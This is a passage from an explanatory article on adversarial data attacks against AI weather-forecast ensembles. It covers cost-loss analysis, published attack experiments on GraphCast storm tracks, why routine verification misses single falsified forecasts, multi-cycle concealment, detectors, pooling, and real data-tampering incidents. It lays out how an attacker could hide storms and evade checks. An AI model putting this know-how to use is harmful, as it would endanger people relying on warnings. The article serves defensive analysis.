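|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 31% | secures the site | €20,000 | €2,300 | €17,700 |
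| 31% | 2.3% | does nothing | €31,000 | €20,000 | €11,000 |
| 90% | 2.3% | does nothing | €90,000 | €20,000 | €70,000 |

In the wind example, the false alarm does more harm than the concealment, because the concealed gale's true probability of 31% is only slightly above the builder's threshold. But a false alarm costs the builder at most the €20,000 spent on protection, whereas hiding a certain gale costs €80,000. For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the worst concealment is 99 times as harmful as the worst false alarm. People tend to have low ratios where lives are at stake, so concealment is usually the greater danger.

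The model leaves out the effect of a false alarm on later decisions. If residents evacuate for a storm that doesn't come, some may stay home for the next one.

Forecasters are also more likely to check a false alarm than a false forecast of ordinary weather. An extreme forecast draws attention days in advance, and they will compare it with other models before they warn a city. A forecast of ordinary weather gives nobody a reason to check.

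A storm that already exists is harder to hide. Hurricane Katrina had crossed Florida before its main landfall near New Orleans, so forecasters could have seen it on satellite images even if no ensemble member had shown it. An attacker would do better to hide the formation of a new storm, or a coming change in an existing storm's strength or track.

Removing a storm may also be technically easier than inventing one elsewhere. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* includes a test on Hurricane Zeta, which struck the US Gulf Coast in 2020. The attack removed Zeta's track from GraphCast's forecast. The researchers then tried to move the storm to false tracks at different average distances from the original. At 755 km, the original track disappeared but no storm appeared on the false one. At 480 km, the storm followed only the first part of the false track. At 240 km and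 180 km, the attack met their criterion for success, a match on at least half of the positions. The test covered one storm in a deterministic model and allowed much larger perturbations than Imgrund and colleagues did.

An attacker might want both effects at once. The same paper describes a hypothetical attacker who steers the forecast of Hurricane Maria towards a region full of oil refineries to profit from the energy market's reaction. The refineries would prepare for a storm that didn't come, and the US East Coast would be under-prepared. Mahendran and colleagues also list agriculture, energy and commodities trading as businesses in which a false forecast could move prices.

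If an attack hid a storm from the forecast, people might well blame the model's ordinary weaknesses. Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) reports on a study in *Science Advances* that found AI models underperform on record-breaking events because they tend to predict weather similar to past weather. This weakness is not universal, since AI ensembles have beaten physics-based ones on record heat in other tests, but forecasters who expect it can readily blame it for a missed record.

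### Why routine verification would not reveal one case

Weather centres verify probability forecasts over many cases, because a single case can hardly prove a probability wrong. If a centre forecasts a 2.3% chance of a gale on 1,000 occasions, about 23 gales should follow, so one gale after such a forecast isn't evidence of tampering.

The Brier score, a common score for probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a centre scores 10,000 independent forecasts of a 2.3% chance of a gale, and a gale follows 2.3% of the time. The score is about 0.0225, with a standard error of 0.0014. If an attacker raises one of these forecasts to 31% and no gale follows, the score rises by 0.00001, about 1/150 of the standard error. If the attacker instead conceals a gale by lowering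 one forecast from 90% to 2.3%, the score rises by about 0.0001, about 1/15 of the standard error.

A reliability check is no better at detecting a false forecast. It collects all the forecasts of, say, about 30% and tests whether the event happened 30% of the time. With 200 such forecasts and 60 gales, one false forecast changes the observed frequency from 30% to 29.9%, while the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Verification could expose an attacker who falsified hundreds of forecasts, but an attacker with a particular target needs to falsify only a few.

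Someone would have to investigate the individual case, for example by rerunning the forecast with many members and then repeating it from analyses that each leave out one satellite. If a storm missing from the original forecast appeared only when one satellite's data were left out, those data would deserve a closer look. This wouldn't prove an attack, because genuine but inaccurate measurements can have the same effect.

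Mahendran and colleagues propose using explainability methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast, in reviews after an event. With a model such as ECMWF's AIFS, investigators can use these methods to trace a forecast only to the gridded analysis, but with experimental models that forecast directly from observations, they could trace it to particular measurements. Mahendran and colleagues warn that small input changes can completely alter an explanation while hardly changing the forecast. An attacker might therefore be able to disguise the explanation too, though the paper includes no experiment on this.

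### Keeping up the attack from one forecast to the next

Imgrund and colleagues write that their fabricated extremes are enough to trigger early warning systems in practice, but they measured forecasts and did not test a warning system. A series of updated forecasts, one every 6 or 12 hours, usually comes between a forecast and a warning.

With a new forecast every 12 hours, an event two days away will appear in the forecasts issued 48, 36, 24 and 12 hours ahead. If an attacker alters only the first, the second will contradict it. To raise a false alarm, the attacker has to alter forecasts only until somebody acts, because a builder who has paid to secure a site against a gale does not get the money back when the next forecast is calm. To hide a real gale, the attacker has to keep altering forecasts until it is too late to act. If securing the site takes 12 hours, that means altering all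 four.

The attack also becomes harder as the event approaches, because a perturbation has less time to grow. Suppose that perturbations double every day and that the attacker wants the same change in the wind each time. The table starts at 48 hours with the average noise increase of 0.08% that was enough to fabricate extreme wind.

| Time before the event | Perturbation, relative to background error | Noise increase |
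|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4.0% | 0.08% |
| 36 hours | 5.7% | 0.16% |
| 24 hours | 8.0% | 0.32% |
| 12 hours | 11.3% | 0.64% |

On these assumptions, an attack a day before the event would exceed the 0.25% limit. The ensemble also becomes narrower, so the mean has to be closer to the threshold to give the same probability. With a standard deviation of 2 m/s instead of 4, a 31% chance of wind above 20 m/s requires a mean of 19 m/s, not 18. However, Ueyama and colleagues' experiment on rain suggests that the table may overstate how hard it is to conceal an event. Their attack removed nearly all the target rain only 12 hours ahead, with a budget that seems to match the 0.25% limit.

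Imgrund and colleagues reply that the attacker could spread smaller changes over many analyses. If half of each change survived into the next analysis, the attacker could keep a perturbation at 4% of background error by adding only 2% each time. But genuine measurements from other instruments pull each analysis back towards the truth, and the perturbation that works best at 48 hours is probably not the one that works best at 24. Imgrund and colleagues did not run an attack over several cycles, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

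Each further analysis gives a defender another chance to catch the attack, with the variance test discussed earlier or with a detector tuned on examples of the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* tests a detector that learns the usual patterns in clean inputs and measures how badly a new input fits them. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught three of ten attacked ones. The researchers then adjusted it using examples of the attack on nine storms and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each storm, and it caught eight of ten. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of clean inputs, neither version caught any. Ten storms is a small sample, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to avoid it.

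### Statistical correction and tracking software

Weather services often correct a model's output statistically, based on how past forecasts compared with what happened. Imgrund and colleagues think this would not undo the attack, and they are mostly right. If a service has found that the model's winds are 2 m/s too strong, it subtracts 2 m/s from every forecast, so an attack that adds 6 m/s still adds 6 m/s.

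Other corrections reduce the attack's effect. Suppose the service replaces each forecast mean m with 2.4 + 0.8m, because past forecasts of strong winds were too high and past forecasts of weak winds were too low. The clean mean of 12 m/s doesn't change, but the attacked mean of 18 m/s becomes 16.8 m/s, and the chance of wind above 20 m/s falls from 31% to 21%, barely above the builder's threshold. To restore the 31%, the attacker would have to add 7.5 m/s to the mean instead of 6, which the published results suggest would be easy.

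Cyclone warnings depend on a separate program that finds the storms in each forecast. The attack on GraphCast used TempestExtremes, which looks for points of low sea-level pressure with a warm core above them and joins them into a track if they meet conditions such as a minimum wind speed. A weather service can run such a program on every ensemble member and count the tracks that pass near a city. If an attacker makes a storm slightly too weak to meet these fixed conditions in some members, those members drop out of the count, even though a forecaster looking at their maps would still see a deep low.

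The program did not stop the attack on GraphCast. The researchers altered only the two starting states and tested nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major storms. The attack produced 65% of the target tracks, and 24% of the tracks it produced were false alarms that followed no target track. An older method, adapted to the same task, produced 4% of the target tracks. The attack could change each value by up to three standard deviations of its normal variation, so the result is weak evidence about perturbations as small as those in the GenCast study.

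### AI ensembles in warnings in 2026

Weather services now run AI ensembles every day, but use them as one source among several. ECMWF runs AIFS ENS alongside its physics-based ensemble and supplies forecasts to national services, which issue the warnings. The US National Hurricane Center consulted an experimental cyclone ensemble from Google DeepMind during the 2025 season, but its forecasters still wrote the official forecasts. No national service appears to issue public warnings from an AI ensemble alone.

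NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, launched a suite of AI global forecast models in late 2025, according to Mother Jones. One part of the suite pools 31 AI members with 31 from NOAA's physics-based ensemble. If an attack raises the AI members' probability of a gale from 2.3% to 31% and the physics-based members stay at 2.3%, the combined probability is 16.7%, so the builder with a threshold of 20% correctly does nothing. If the true probability is 31% and the attack lowers the AI members' probability to 2.3%, the combined probability is again 16.7%, and the builder wrongly does nothing. Pooling therefore prevents the false alarm in the first case but not the missed warning in the second. If the gale were nearly certain, the physics-based members alone would keep the combined probability above 20%, and the builder would act.

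Pooling helps only as long as services keep their physics-based models. Imgrund and colleagues argue that services should delay large-scale deployment of AI models unless they can fully trust the data sources. For safety-critical uses, such as military and space operations, they call for using only observations from trusted sources, even though this might make the forecasts less accurate. But a service that adds an AI ensemble to its physics-based one keeps its existing checks. The risk grows when it retires the physics-based ensemble or lets an automatic system act on the AI forecast.

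According to Mother Jones, staffing cuts have forced the US National Weather Service to scale back satellites and balloon launches, though a spokesperson says the service still collects a wealth of data every day. With fewer balloons, each remaining satellite carries more weight in the analysis, and fewer independent measurements would contradict false data from one of them.

The European Union's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because national governments are responsible for issuing warnings. Mahendran and colleagues recommend that weather services adopt voluntary codes that include human oversight and cybersecurity.

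### Recorded incidents

Mahendran and colleagues write in a February 2026 white paper that attacks on AI forecasting models "have not been observed in operational systems" and would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. There appear to be no later reports of such an attack, although other kinds of interference with weather data have occurred.

In 2014, intruders entered NOAA's computer systems and disrupted satellite data that weather models used. As far as is publicly known, the forecasts suffered from missing data rather than false data, which would have been harder to notice. The case still shows that outsiders have reached the systems that handle satellite measurements.

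The closest case to false observations is more recent and much cruder. In April 2026 a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded a sudden jump, and a trader made money from it on Polymarket, where people bet on real events. Another sensor in Paris showed no jump, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People on online forums suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station, then filed a complaint with the airport police. The police had not announced a result at the time.

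The suspected tampering in Paris changed the measurement that decided the bet, not a forecast model, but it shows that a small financial motive may be enough for someone to interfere with weather data. It came to light because a nearby instrument gave a different reading, whereas the perturbations in the GenCast study are designed to stay within ordinary errors everywhere.

The lack of known attacks on AI forecasting models is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried one. Weather services have run AI ensembles operationally only since 2025, so there has been little time for an attack. A single successful attack would also have barely changed the verification scores, and people would probably have mistaken it for an ordinary bad forecast.
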